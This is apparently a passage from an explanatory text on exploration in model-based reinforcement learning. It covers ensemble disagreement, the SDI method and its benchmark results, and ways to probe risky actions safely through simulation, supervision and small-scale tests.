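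This approach works as long as the estimated errors are in the right order, even if their sizes are wrong. The five straight-line braking models disagree by about 0.2 metres at 10 m/s and 0.4 metres at 20 m/s, although the true error at 20 m/s is 20 metres. If the engineer offered one environment at each of these speeds, the agent would correctly choose the faster one. If the choice were between 5 and 10 m/s, it would choose 10 m/s, because the models disagree by only 0.1 metres at 5 m/s.

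Research since then, including Berger and colleagues' results on long imagined sequences, has weakened the case for relying on disagreement. An engineer could reserve some of the training for randomly chosen environments, but this would use samples in places the agent already knows. Neither disagreement nor random choice can select an environment that the simulator doesn't include.

### Comparing imagined actions

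Agents that explore through imagination continue to improve at their tasks. *Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026) describes SDI, a method for agents that, like Dreamer, use imagined experience to train an actor, the network that chooses actions. SDI uses the world model in two ways during training.

To decide what to explore, the agent imagines five different action sequences from the same state and predicts the reward from each. It also imagines the actor's own sequence three times, with different random outcomes. The exploration bonus is the spread between the five predictions divided by the spread between the three repeats. A high bonus means the choice of action seems to affect the predicted reward more than chance does. The bonus fades out after the agent first succeeds at the task.

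The agent also searches for a better plan than the actor's. It simulates the best plan it finds and the actor's plan four more times each. It follows the plan it found only if that plan's average advantage over the actor's is more than twice the spread between the repeated simulations of the actor's plan.

The table compares SDI with five other agents. The first two rows show average success rates, and the last shows the average reward per episode.

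| Tasks | SDI | Best other agent | Plan2Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten robot-arm tasks (Meta-World) | 84% | 60% | 5% |
| Three robot-hand tasks (Adroit) | 76% | 40% | 32% |
| Five control tasks (DM-Control) | 546 | 522 | 343 |

Plan2Explore, which explores where its ensemble's predictions differ, came last on the robot-arm tasks. Tran and Yu point out that learning how an environment behaves differs from making progress on a particular task.

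Much of SDI's advantage seems to come from its check on plans. On three difficult robot-arm tasks, the full method succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 32% when the agent followed every plan it found. A version with a permanent exploration bonus and no planning succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 8% for the basic agent. The method also needs a lot of computation, because the robot-arm agents mostly had 700,000 steps of experience and the planner considers 256 sequences in each round of its search.

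SDI's extra simulations remove random variation from a plan's score, but they don't correct errors in the model. In the earlier example of a planner that picks the best of 100 equally good plans, they would eliminate the average overestimate of 2.5 if it came from random variation between simulations, but would repeat it if it came from fixed errors in the model. Tran and Yu acknowledge that their comparison doesn't correct errors that affect both the plan and the actor's sequence. The model's errors also limit the exploration bonus. As with Plan2Explore, if the model represents a door as a wall, the agent never imagines the room behind the door.

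### Probing without an accident

Methods such as random and novelty-driven trials let an agent test actions regardless of what its model expects, so it may also try actions the model predicts are dangerous. If 1% of an agent's available actions would destroy it and it acts at random in one round in 20, it has a 50% chance of surviving about 1,400 rounds. The simulated scientists and the tic-tac-toe agents could explore this way because their mistakes had no harmful consequences.

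Probing in simulation is therefore a partial answer, provided that the simulator doesn't share the agent's mistake. In a simulator where a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, the results would immediately contradict the straight-line model, and the agent could test at 20 m/s without risk. But if the simulator left out brake overheating, it would also be wrong about high speeds. ReQueST's imagined accidents have the same weakness when a learned model generates them.

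Supervision reduces the risk but also restricts what the agent can learn. If a supervisor stops 95% of the destructive actions in the example, the agent has a 50% chance of surviving about 28,000 rounds instead of 1,400. If the supervisor also stops harmless but unfamiliar actions, the agent never sees their results, and reweighting can't make up for the missing results. A mentor could provide some of these results by demonstrating the actions, and a safe set could let the agent approach the actions gradually, as long as the set's limits don't come from the same wrong model.

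The agent can also test on a small scale, where a mistake does little harm. For the braking agent, a test at 5 m/s is safer than one at 10 and shows that the relationship is curved. With the wider model class, the results at these two speeds are enough to show that a car at 20 m/s can't stop within 30 metres. Small trials can miss effects that appear only at full scale, such as brakes overheating. But many tests are dangerous only because of when the agent runs them. The driver who has never tried the motorway in rush hour could try it on a morning when she has no flight to catch.
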